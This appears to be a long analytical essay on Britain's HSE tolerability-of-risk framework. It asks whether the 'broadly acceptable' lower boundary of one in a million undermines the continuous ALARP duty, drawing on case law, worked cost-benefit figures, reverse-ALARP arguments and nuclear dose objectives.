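# The broadly acceptable risk region and whether safety duties should stop there

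## How a lower boundary could undo a continuous safety duty

The broadly acceptable region is the lowest of three bands into which British safety regulators sort risks to human life. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and an activity that creates them normally has to change or stop. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if whoever creates them keeps reducing them as far as is reasonable. Risks in the bottom band are so small that regulators do not normally press for further action. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first published the scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to every hazard in its remit in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE still relies on the scheme, and the scheme's principles have not changed.

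The bottom band is slightly at odds with the surrounding law. A duty holder, the person or organisation with the legal safety duty, must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and that duty does not end at any particular level of risk. If regulators nevertheless stop pressing for reductions below a set level, duty holders may come to treat reaching that level as the whole duty. For low risks, an open-ended obligation would then have become the kind of fixed limit it is meant to improve on. How much this matters depends on how much leeway the level gives duty holders and what they may do with it.

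### Threshold rules and headroom

The simplest safety rule is a numerical limit. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give that figure as an example of a risk threshold, a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and discuss whether AI companies should set such limits too. With a threshold, everyone knows where the limit is, and a duty holder below it can get on with its work. But the rule gives that duty holder no reason to reduce risk further, even if it could easily do much better.

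Take a chemical plant that sits exactly at an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, where the figure is the yearly chance that the most exposed neighbour dies in an accident there. The owner installs better valves, which halve the risk to 1 in 20,000. The owner then doubles the plant's output. If risk rises in step with output, the neighbour is back at 1 in 10,000 and the plant is back at its limit, entirely within the rule. The owner has gained production from the valves and the neighbour has gained nothing. (Society gets more chemicals, which may well be worth having, but nobody had to weigh that against the neighbour's risk.)

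The owner used up headroom, which is the gap between the lowest risk a duty holder could reasonably achieve and the risk the rules allow. The owner could equally have used it up by skipping maintenance until the risk had doubled.

### How ALARP removes headroom

A continuous duty is meant to remove that gap. The British version is called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". British statutes mostly use "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP, but *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its newer staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting. Under ALARP, a duty holder must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth, even if the risk is already under a limit.

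An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless it can show gross disproportion, meaning that the sacrifice in money, time or trouble greatly outweighs the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

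For the cases in between, HSE has no formula, only rules of thumb. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its now withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major hazards, HSE said a duty holder should accept a ratio of cost to benefit of 1 or possibly 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable, and of 10 or more at the upper limit. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. A duty holder just under the upper limit should therefore expect to spend up to £10 million or so per death prevented, and one near the bottom of the tolerable region perhaps £1 million to £2 million. The duty therefore weakens as the risk falls, well before the risk reaches any lower boundary.

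Most workplaces never do this calculation, because HSE usually accepts established good practice as enough. Duty holders have to review new methods from time to time and adopt those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. But ALARP does not mean that standards must rise for ever, and HSE lists that belief among the common fallacies about it.

Under ALARP, the plant's owner had to fit the valves unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk they removed, and gets no credit for having done so. When output doubles, the owner must look again for further measures, and more of them will be required because there is more risk to remove. The owner also cannot let maintenance slide. HSE told its major-hazard inspectors that relaxing controls would be exceptional, for instance where new evidence showed a substance to be far less toxic than previously thought.

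Britain also sets upper limits, and the duty still applies below them. For example, HSE (2025) says that its control limit for asbestos is not a level below which the cancer risk becomes acceptable. Employers must prevent exposure where they can, and keep it ALARP where they can't.

### Where the duty gives way to output

ALARP governs safety measures, and HSE counts any productivity losses that result directly from a measure as part of its cost. Running a plant at half speed would certainly make it safer, but the lost output would count as a cost. Lost output will often be the largest cost of such a measure.

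To use invented figures, suppose the doubled output adds 1 in 20,000 to the yearly risk of death for each of 100 neighbours. That is 0.005 expected deaths a year, or £5,000 at HSE's 2001 figure. Even with a factor of 10 in favour of safety, the owner can argue that giving up the extra output is grossly disproportionate once it is worth more than £50,000 a year, which is very little for a chemical plant.

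A regulator might answer that declining to expand is no productivity loss, since the plant loses nothing it had before. HSE's list of allowable costs does not address this. HSE does, however, normally judge further measures starting from the present situation in the undertaking, which helps an owner who expands first and argues afterwards. The practical guidance also favours the owner, because it treats closure as the limit of what operators can do to reduce risk rather than as one of the measures to consider. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn text on the regulations for sites that could have a major accident, HSE had operators list everything more they could do to reduce risk, and remarked that only a minority would find nothing left short of closing the plant.

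A continuous duty stops a duty holder from using headroom to take less care. It only partly stops them from using headroom to increase output, and beyond that the upper limit has to constrain the risk.

### The three regions in numbers

HSE sets the upper limit on the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The lower boundary, between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk, is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE defends the lower figure by comparing it with other risks. A person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, and people accept risks of around 1 in a million or more when they use gas and electricity or travel by air.

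HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. It also acknowledges that the upper limits rarely constrain industry, because most British industries do far better than the limits require. It expects ALARP to reduce a risk until it is in the broadly acceptable region or near the bottom of the tolerable one.

### How much headroom a lower boundary restores

Let L be the upper limit, B the lower boundary and r the lowest reasonably practicable risk for a given plant output. A pure threshold rule allows any risk up to L, which leaves the duty holder headroom of L − r. A continuous duty with no lower boundary requires the duty holder to reduce risk to r, which leaves no headroom. If the duty actually stops at B, the duty holder may run a risk of B, which restores headroom of B − r. If r is above B, the boundary restores no headroom, because the duty holder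 runs out of reasonably practicable measures before reaching it.

The restored share is the part of the threshold rule's headroom that comes back:

(B − r) / (L − r)

Since B is smaller than L, this fraction is largest when r is zero, where it equals B/L. For the British public figures, B/L is 1 in a million divided by 1 in 10,000, or 1%. For workers it is 0.1%. The table shows some cases for the public, with risks in deaths per million people per year.

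| Lowest reasonably practicable risk (r) | Headroom under a threshold rule (L − r) | Headroom restored | Restored share | Possible rise in risk from r to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.99 | 0.99% | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.50% | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.1-fold |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 0% | none |

On this measure the British boundary undoes almost nothing, because the two lines are a hundredfold apart. Other schemes put them closer together. In July 2025 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory proposed keeping the American dose limit for radiation workers and abolishing every duty to go lower, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That would make B equal to L and restore all of the headroom.

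The last column of the table is a reason to be more concerned about the 1%. A duty holder that could reasonably reduce a risk to 1 in 100 million may run a hundred times that risk and still be under the boundary. This adds very little to the neighbour's absolute risk, but it means the duty holder is taking far less care than it reasonably could.

The number of people exposed also matters, but the model leaves it out because L, B and r all describe the risk to one person. At £1 million per death prevented, removing a yearly risk of 1 in a million is worth £1 a year for each person exposed. For a plant with 200 neighbours, that justifies spending £200 a year on extra safety, or £400 with a factor of 2. Hardly any measure is that cheap, so ALARP would require about the same measures without a boundary, and the boundary only saves people from having to prove that further measures aren't justified.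 This seems to be the best argument for having one. With ten million people exposed, the same calculation justifies spending £10 million a year to prevent ten expected deaths a year, and the boundary could excuse a duty holder from measures well worth taking.

HSE does not decide such cases on the risk figure alone. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the boundary. HSE still took firm enforcement action where appropriate, because landlords who skipped safety checks were exposing their tenants to an above-average risk.

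### Stopping and letting risk rise again

A duty holder below the boundary might be free to stop looking for further risk reductions, and it might also be free to let its risk rise back to the boundary. People who argue about lower boundaries often conflate these two permissions. The second is the one that matters for the kind of headroom the chemical plant used.

Suppose a plant has reduced its risk to 2 in 10 million. If the boundary only allows it to stop, it need not fit another safety device, but it must keep the ones it has. If the boundary also allows a rise, the plant can become five times as dangerous, through cheaper maintenance or growth, before anyone objects. Under the stricter reading, the restored headroom goes only to duty holders that come down to the boundary from above and stop there, or that design a new plant to land on it. That reading has the awkward side effect of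 giving duty holders a reason not to reduce risk far below the boundary, since they could not let it rise again.

HSE tells inspectors that relaxing controls would be exceptional, which suggests that risk should not drift back up. But in its guide for newer staff, HSE also accepts that a duty holder may drop from a stricter standard it set itself to one that counts as ALARP. If every risk below the boundary counts as ALARP, then any measure that reduces the risk further looks like a stricter standard that the duty holder chose and may drop. HSE never draws that conclusion, and reaching it requires combining two documents with different purposes. Risk could also rise through growth, because a rule against relaxing controls would not apply to a plant that doubles its output and keeps all its controls.

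### Boundaries in law, in enforcement and by presumption

A lower boundary can also have more or less legal force. If the boundary is set in law, the duty ends there. Below it, inspectors cannot demand another measure, and courts cannot find that the duty holder should have taken one. The duty holder therefore gets the full B − r and can plan on it. The Idaho proposal is of this type.

A lower boundary can limit enforcement while the duty continues below it. Under HSE's 2001 framework, for example, HSE would not usually ask for further action in the broadly acceptable region, but duty holders must still reduce risks there wherever it is reasonably practicable. The courts ultimately decide whether a duty holder has complied, so one that stops at the boundary could be found in breach if its compliance is challenged after an accident.

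A presumptive boundary is a middle option, under which the duty counts as met below the line unless there is strong reason to think otherwise. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites came close to this. If an operator in the broadly acceptable region followed good practice, inspectors were to assume that further measures were not reasonably practicable, although the operator should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. Under the guidance, the required ratio of cost to benefit fell from a minimum of 1 just above the line to zero at the line, so even a measure worth more than it cost might not be required. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), written for the British prime minister, has since proposed a presumption for the nuclear industry, under which risks at or below broadly acceptable levels would count as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons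 to the contrary".

Duty holders do not always distinguish between these types. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) wrote *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* to correct common errors in how industry uses HSE's figures. They describe a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable "without the need for further expenditure on risk reduction measures". HSE's framework does not go that far. They all work for one consultancy, so their paper is weak evidence about industry as a whole. But an operator that accepted their summary would be treating an enforcement boundary as a legal one.

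## The Health and Safety Executive's framework and the law beneath it

HSE's framework began with a planning inquiry. In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, which then ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted to build a new type of reactor at Sizewell on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, heard evidence for more than two years and in 1987 recommended that the government approve the station, Sizewell B. But he thought regulators' explanations of their safety judgements gave the public too little information to see why a given nuclear risk counted as low enough, so he also recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk to workers and the public that it considered tolerable.

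HSE set out its framework in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to control it and reduce it where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE therefore gave the lowest region its own name, broadly acceptable. Its 1992 diagram noted that operators in that region need not do detailed work to demonstrate ALARP, but must maintain assurance that the risk remains at this level. This mainly reduced operators' paperwork. HSE did not make clear whether "this level" meant the plant's present risk or any risk below the region's upper limit.

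The rules of thumb for gross disproportion also go back to Sizewell. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from HSE's evidence to the inquiry, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE circulated a version for all industries in 1999, received more than 150 responses, and published the final text, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, in 2001. In the preface HSE stressed that it was explaining its own decisions, not telling duty holders what to do. Many firms wanted to copy the method, and HSE welcomed this as long as they allowed for the different context. The difference matters most for the lowest risks. An inspectorate has to stop checking below some level of risk because its staff is limited, which doesn't justify an employer stopping at the same level.

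### What HSE wrote about the lowest region

In the 2001 text, HSE says that risks in the broadly acceptable region are generally regarded as insignificant and adequately controlled. They come from activities that are not very hazardous in themselves, or from hazardous activities that duty holders can and do readily control. HSE says it would not usually require further action "unless reasonably practicable measures are available".

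The condition leaves almost no concession, because the general legal duty only ever covers reasonably practicable measures, whatever the level of risk. On a literal reading, HSE is promising not to ask for measures that the general duty would not have required anyway. The condition also confirms that the duty still applies in the lowest region, and that weighing costs against benefits is the main test there as well as in the middle region.

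HSE's later guidance gave the boundary more practical effect. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) allows inspectors to decide not to pursue a duty holder who has brought the risk into the region if further action would reduce it only slightly. HSE presents this as a way of prioritising its resources, and repeats that the legal duty remains. In its withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites, HSE went further and assumed that nothing beyond good practice was reasonably practicable in the region. An operator could therefore have received three different answers about what the region meant, depending on which document the inspector used.

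HSE expects duty holders to follow good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates", so the expectation applies even when the risk is very low. Good practice here means standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law, such as approved codes and published engineering standards. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the employer must fit one, even if people use the machine only briefly and a calculation puts the operator's yearly risk without the guard at 1 in 3 million.

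### Why one in a million

HSE's comparison with the average person's yearly chance of dying makes an extra risk of 1 in a million look smaller than it is for young people, because old people account for most deaths. In the tables that HSE printed in 2001, a girl aged 5 to 14 had a 1 in 8,696 chance of dying each year. The extra risk raises the average person's chance of dying by about 0.01% and hers by nearly 0.9%, which is still a small increase but about ninety times larger in proportion.

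HSE also argues that activities that kill about one person in a million each year, taken together, make the country richer and healthier. Electricity carries roughly this risk, but it saves many more lives than it takes by lighting and heating homes and running lifts and life-support machines. The argument is convincing for electricity but less so for a particular plant with the same risk, because the boundary applies to the plant without anyone checking its benefits.

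One in a million is a demanding limit for the risk to workers. Between 1996 and 2001, the yearly risk of a fatal accident was 1 in 125,000 for British employees as a whole and 1 in 333,000 in service industries. No industry in HSE's table was within the broadly acceptable region. The safest, the manufacture of electrical and optical equipment, had a risk of 1 in 500,000. A typical job could fall within the region only if the employer assessed its hazards one at a time, which raises the question of how finely an employer may divide them.

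An employer could also divide the exposure among more people. If ten workers take turns beside a dangerous machine, each bears a tenth of the risk, although the expected number of deaths is the same. HSE gives the example of an employer who periodically dismisses and replaces staff so that nobody is exposed for long. It guards against this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as forty hours a week beside the hazard, because that person's risk doesn't fall when workers are rotated or replaced.

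In its planning advice, HSE does stop at an individual risk of 1 in a million a year. When a council considers new housing near a hazardous plant, HSE advises against most significant developments where the risk exceeds 10 in a million. Between 1 and 10 in a million, it looks more closely, including at how many people would live there. Below 1 in a million, it raises no safety objection to ordinary housing. This is only advice, and it concerns where people may live rather than how the plant must operate. But it allows the number of people at risk to grow as long as each person's risk stays below 1 in a million.

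### A statute without a lower boundary

The main British safety statute is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of their employees. Section 3 requires them, with the same qualification, to run their business so that other people are not exposed to risks to their health or safety. Neither section sets a risk threshold for the duty. Breach is a crime, and under section 40 the accused has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Some regulations made under the Act impose absolute duties, for which a low risk is no defence.

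HSE cannot add a lower boundary to the Act by publishing one, because courts decide what "reasonably practicable" means. Their usual test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which a widow sued after the side of an underground roadway fell on her husband, a miner, and killed him. The Board cited the cost of shoring up its roadways in its defence. The Court of Appeal found for the widow because the Board had not shown that securing this roadway was impracticable.

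Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner had to weigh them before any accident, and had a defence if the two were grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". In SHP, a British magazine for safety professionals, *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was not a criminal case and arose under the Coal Mines Act 1911. HSE nevertheless applies the test to the 1974 Act.

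Asquith judged whether a risk was insignificant by comparing it with what it would take to avert it. A yearly risk of 1 in a million may be significant in relation to the price of a padlock, and a risk a hundred times larger may be insignificant in relation to closing a pit. HSE calls every risk in its lowest region insignificant without making this comparison. Its framework will therefore conflict with the case law when a very small risk has a very cheap remedy.

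Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011) cast doubt on whether the disproportion has to be gross. Workers in knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels below 90 decibels, the limit in a 1972 official code of practice. They sued in negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Supreme Court ruled largely for the employers, by three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, called gross disproportion an unjustified gloss on the statutory words. In his view, employers only had to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

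The case concerned an older Act, and HSE has not changed its approach. On a page last updated in 2023, HSE still derives gross disproportion from Edwards. If the courts applied Lord Mance's view to the 1974 Act, the effect would be largest near the upper limit, where HSE's factor of 10 might fall to about 1. Little would change near the lower boundary, where HSE asks for a factor of only 1 or 2.

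The noise code also shows how a court might treat a lower boundary. It described 90 decibels as a maximum rather than a desirable level, and encouraged employers to go lower where they reasonably could. The majority nevertheless held that an ordinary employer could rely on the figure until the late 1980s, which made it close to a fixed limit for civil liability. An employer who stopped reducing a risk at one in a million could try the same argument with HSE's framework. The argument would be weaker in one respect, because the noise code gave employers advice, while HSE wrote the framework to explain its own decisions. But 90 decibels was known to damage some people's hearing, and one in a million is a far smaller risk, which would make the argument stronger.

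### Whether a court could convict below the boundary

If a worker dies from a hazard whose risk the employer had estimated at 1 in 2 million a year, and HSE prosecutes, the prosecution first has to prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk. According to HSE, the courts have read "risk" in section 3 as the possibility of danger, so nobody needs to have been in actual danger. The House of Lords set a rough lower limit in R v Chargot (2008), where Lord Hope said that the Act deals with material risks, which a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, and not with trivial or fanciful ones.

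R v Tangerine Confectionery (2011) shows how courts apply this. The Court of Appeal heard appeals from two companies together. An employee of one had died inside a sweet-making machine while trying to clear it, and an employee of the other had died when a vehicle hit him as he picked litter beside a road. The companies argued that the accidents had not been foreseeable. The court dismissed both appeals. It agreed that foreseeability matters, because a danger nobody could foresee is hardly a risk in the ordinary sense. The prosecution must show that the danger was foreseeable, but need not show that the actual accident was. Whether the risk was material or trivial is a question for the jury.

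None of these judges expressed triviality as a number. In R v Porter (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction after a three-year-old jumped from some playground steps and later died. It regarded the steps as part of the everyday risks of childhood. A jury might well see an unguarded machine differently, even if a consultant had calculated the same probability for both. In the machine case, the defence could show the jury HSE's description of such risks as insignificant. The prosecution could reply that the death makes an estimate of 1 in 2 million harder to believe, and that the estimate was an average that may not have fitted the conditions on the day.

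If the jury finds a material risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. This is easier if the missing precaution was expensive, because the cost will easily outweigh the tiny benefit of removing so small a risk, but the employer has very little defence if the precaution was cheap and familiar. A court could therefore convict for a risk below the boundary, most plausibly after a death that a cheap precaution would have prevented. The low probability would still count at sentencing, since judges in England and Wales grade these offences partly by how likely the harm was.

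Without a death, such a case would probably never reach court. In England and Wales, a prosecution under the Act generally has to be brought by an inspector or have the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. An injured person cannot sue for breach of sections 2 or 3 and has to sue in negligence instead. So if inspectors decide not to pursue risks in the lowest region, few other people can enforce the duty, and a firm with no accidents may feel that its legal duty effectively ends at the boundary.

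### What is left to buy at one in a million

A formula makes it possible to test the claim that the boundary excuses duty holders from very little. The annual spending worth making on a safety measure is

S = V × D × Δr × N

where V is the value of preventing one death, D the disproportion factor, Δr the yearly individual risk that the measure removes, and N the number of people exposed. Multiplying Δr by N gives the expected number of deaths prevented per year. Multiplying that by V turns it into money, and D then tilts the result towards safety.

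HSE explains V as what people will pay for small reductions in risk, though it is easy to misread as the price of a life. If a 1 in 100,000 reduction is worth £10 to the average person, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE takes V from the government's figure for road deaths and doubles it for cancer. It put V at about £1.65 million in 2008. V is now somewhat above £2 million, so £2 million is a convenient round number.

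If 100 people each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, a measure that removes the risk completely prevents 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 deaths a year, or one death every ten thousand years. At £2 million per death, that is worth £200 a year, or £2 for each person. With a factor of 2, the owner should spend up to £400 a year.

Many safety measures incur most of their cost at the start, so a single sum is more useful than a yearly figure. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which makes £200 a year for 25 years worth about £4,100 today. A factor of 2 raises this to £8,300. That sum has to cover equipment, installation, training and maintenance for the whole period, and it applies only to a measure that eliminates the risk. A measure that halves the risk is worth half as much. A consultant's report on whether any measure is worthwhile could itself use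 up most of the budget.

Counting injuries as well as deaths raises the figure, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion. HSE drafted a checklist for these calculations, which survives as the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) of UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators. Its example is a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. At the values of the time, and without discounting, preventing the deaths was worth £6,250 and preventing the injuries another £1,950, for a total of £8,200. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably spend about £82,000 to eliminate the risk.

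The checklist uses a factor of up to 10 in that example because so many people could die at once. The explosion would kill or injure 260 people. If each were equally likely to be among the 20 dead, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 1.3 million, which is below the boundary, though people close to the vessel would presumably face more. For a risk that low, HSE's rule of thumb for individual risk gives a factor of 1 or 2 at most, or even zero under its later guidance for major-accident sites. A boundary based only on individual risk would therefore have excused the company from most of the spending that HSE considered reasonable, which is one reason HSE also looks at societal risk.

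The case for the boundary also depends on the number of people exposed. The table applies the formula to measures that remove a yearly risk of 1 in a million, with V at £2 million.

| People exposed | Expected deaths prevented per year | Spending worth making per year (D = 1) | Spending worth making per year (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | £200 | £400 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
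| 1,000,000 | 1 | £2 million | £4 million |

The bottom row is a practical problem. In the late 1990s, for example, the average risk from gas was below the boundary, but gas still killed around 38 people a year across Great Britain. Preventing all of those deaths would be worth about £75 million a year at today's value.

### Reverse ALARP

Operators can argue against adding a safeguard because it would improve safety only slightly, and they can use the same reasoning to justify removing an existing one. Safety engineers call this second argument reverse ALARP. The operator calculates that the risk would stay low without the safeguard and that keeping it would cost far more than the extra safety is worth, and concludes that ALARP no longer requires it.

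*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), published by the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, describes a common offshore version of this argument. A safeguard on an ageing installation stops working, and the operator argues that because the installation has only a few years left, the cost of repair is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Invented figures for a plant with 100 neighbours show why this is tempting. A detector fails, and each neighbour's risk of being killed by the plant rises from 2 in 10 million a year to 1 in a million, exactly at the boundary. The detector was preventing 0.00008 expected deaths a year, worth £160 a year. A replacement costs £5,000. If the plant will run for another 25 years, the benefit is £4,000 before discounting, or £8,000 with a disproportion factor of 2, and the operator should buy the detector. If the plant will close in five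 years, the benefit is £800, or £1,600 with the factor, and the operator can claim gross disproportion. The neighbours would then live with five times the previous risk until the plant closes.

The formula gives much more protection to safeguards that provide most of the risk reduction. If the failed device had been reducing the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, it would have been worth nearly £20,000 a year, and the owner would have to replace it even if the plant had only a year left. Reverse ALARP works best for the last few safeguards on a plant that is already very safe, and these determine where in the broadly acceptable region the plant sits.

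HSE's practice of starting the calculation from the current situation makes it easier to argue against replacing a broken detector. While the detector works, it is part of the current situation, and removing it isn't a risk reduction measure that anyone needs to evaluate. Once it breaks, the current situation is a plant without a working detector, so the replacement looks like a new measure that has to be justified. An operator who lets equipment decay would therefore keep getting a more favourable starting point.

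HSE blocks reverse ALARP mainly by saying that cost-benefit analysis cannot be used to undermine existing standards and good practice. In its 2001 framework, HSE also aims for control regimes that improve or at least maintain standards. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, which contrasts good and bad practice through 26 case studies, includes reverse ALARP among its pitfalls.

There are good reasons for being this strict. HSE warned its major-hazard inspectors that estimates of how often very rare accidents happen could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the detector's real benefit is ten times the estimate, it is worth £1,600 a year instead of £160, and the operator should replace it even with five years left. An operator who wants to avoid the expense also has a reason to choose the lower estimate. Requiring like-for-like replacement avoids a dispute over the estimate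 every time something breaks.

Oil & Gas UK agrees with HSE. It says that reinstating or repairing a measure the operator originally installed must constitute good practice, unless the original reason for the measure has changed, for instance because the hazard is gone. This goes further than HSE's definition supports. HSE defines good practice as a standard that it has recognised as satisfying the law, and distinguishes it from best practice, which usually exceeds the legal minimum. An extra detector does not become a recognised standard just because an unusually cautious operator installed it. HSE's guide for newer staff also lets duty holders drop standards that go beyond ALARP.

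The law is slightly less strict than HSE's policy. Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act require the employer to do what is reasonably practicable now, but they do not prohibit every increase in risk. Keeping a working safeguard usually costs only its upkeep, so an employer can rarely show that keeping it is unreasonable. Replacing a broken one costs more, and a court that simply weighed cost against risk might excuse an employer for not replacing it when HSE would not.

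The broadly acceptable region therefore does not give operators general permission to let risk increase. An operator cannot use it to justify abandoning recognised good practice, even if the risk would stay under one in a million. Operators have more scope to remove safeguards that go beyond good practice, where HSE's objection is weaker and the sums involved are smallest. How much risk could return this way depends on how much of a plant's safety comes from these extra safeguards, and HSE has no figure for that.

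### HSE's review of its guidance

HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which it published in 2001 and last amended, with minor changes, in 2003. It is also turning the tolerability framework into web pages, but says it does not intend to change the principles. By contrast, the nuclear review that the government commissioned in 2025 proposes redefining proportionality for that industry.

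The guidance around the framework has changed more. HSE has withdrawn its two documents for inspectors of major hazards, which contained the assumption that good practice is enough in the lowest region and the warning that relaxing controls would be exceptional. The assumption was HSE's clearest support for duty holders stopping at the boundary, and the warning was its clearest instruction to inspectors not to let risk rise back to it. The 2001 principles are too general to replace either. If an inspector found that a plant's risk had risen from 2 in 10 million to 9 in 10 million with every good-practice control still in place, the inspector would have to work out from the general duty whether anything was wrong.

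## British nuclear regulation from 2006 to 2026

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a division of HSE until 2013, licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain. It applies the same 1974 Act and the same three regions of risk as HSE, but it has expressed the regions as numbers for radiation doses and accidents, so its inspectors have had more precise instructions than HSE's. The holder of a nuclear site licence must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the site is safe to operate. ONR's inspectors judge safety cases with the help of guidance called the Safety Assessment Principles. In 2025 and 2026 the government, the regulators and the nuclear industry argued over the numbers at the lower boundary, and ONR proposed to raise several of them.

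### Basic Safety Levels and Basic Safety Objectives

Radiation specialists measure dose in sieverts (Sv) or, more often, millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

ONR's 2014 principles contain nine numerical targets. Each has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, at the top of the tolerable region, and a lower figure, the Basic Safety Objective, at the top of the broadly acceptable region. Some figures are doses and others are frequencies or risks of accidents.

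ONR expects every new facility to meet the Basic Safety Levels. Two of them, 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for members of the public, are also legal limits that operators must meet. A plant that misses one of the other levels may keep running only if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to improve safety in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the plant down or restricting its operation.

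The objectives, by contrast, are on paper only a boundary in enforcement. According to Fingleton, ONR's policy is that further study of a safety case beyond an objective would not be a reasonable use of ONR's resources. The law still requires the duty holder to meet a higher standard of safety if that is reasonably practicable. The duty holder may also stop before reaching the objective if nothing more is reasonably practicable.

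### How one in a million becomes 0.02 mSv

The objective for people living off the site combines two assumptions. One is HSE's lower boundary, a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million. The other is the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose of radiation, however small, raises the chance of a fatal cancer in proportion to its size. The usual rate is 5% per sievert. A yearly dose of 0.02 mSv is 0.00002 Sv, so the risk is

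0.00002 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

Because radiation-induced cancers take years to develop, the result is the chance that one year's dose eventually kills the person, not the chance of dying in that year.

The same calculation gives less tidy results for the other doses.

| Dose level | mSv per year | Fatal risk from one year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit, workers | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
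| Legal limit, public | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Objective, employees who work with radiation | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Objective, other employees on the site | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Objective, people off the site | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The legal limit for workers matches HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000, and the legal limit for the public is twice as strict as HSE's 1 in 10,000. But the objective for radiation workers carries fifty times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable. Fingleton writes that the dose objectives in general come from HSE's risk regions and the linear model, but of the three objectives in the table, only the off-site figure fits that description.

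The linear model is disputed. Some critics argue that radiation does no harm below a certain threshold, in which case a dose of 0.02 mSv might carry no risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, acknowledges that the effects of low doses are uncertain but still supports the model as the best tool available. Taken literally, the model implies that the average Briton's 2.7 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400 a year, which is more than HSE would normally let an industry impose on the public.

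### The charge that ALARP works as a ratchet

In 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. Its final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review*, appeared that November with 47 recommendations. Fingleton calls the industry's safety record excellent and says the taskforce does not intend to weaken safety. He also says Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blames this partly on how the sector applies ALARP. He says the sector sometimes uses ALARP to push risks and doses ever lower, even when the benefits are negligible or the costs disproportionate.

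His clearest example is from 2006, when the regulator updated its principles and lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR notes that estimates of how harmful radiation is had not changed significantly. The change probably affected workers more than neighbours, since the objective for neighbours follows from a risk of 1 in a million and a risk factor of 5% per sievert, neither of which depends on the doses operators achieve. Such a policy gives operators a reason not to reduce doses further than they have to, because the regulator may later come to expect the lower doses.

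Good practice can tighten in a similar way, because the newest plant and its safety case help to define good practice for the next one. Fingleton argues that if operators and inspectors then treat good practice as compulsory, the demands grow with each generation of plants even though the risk does not.

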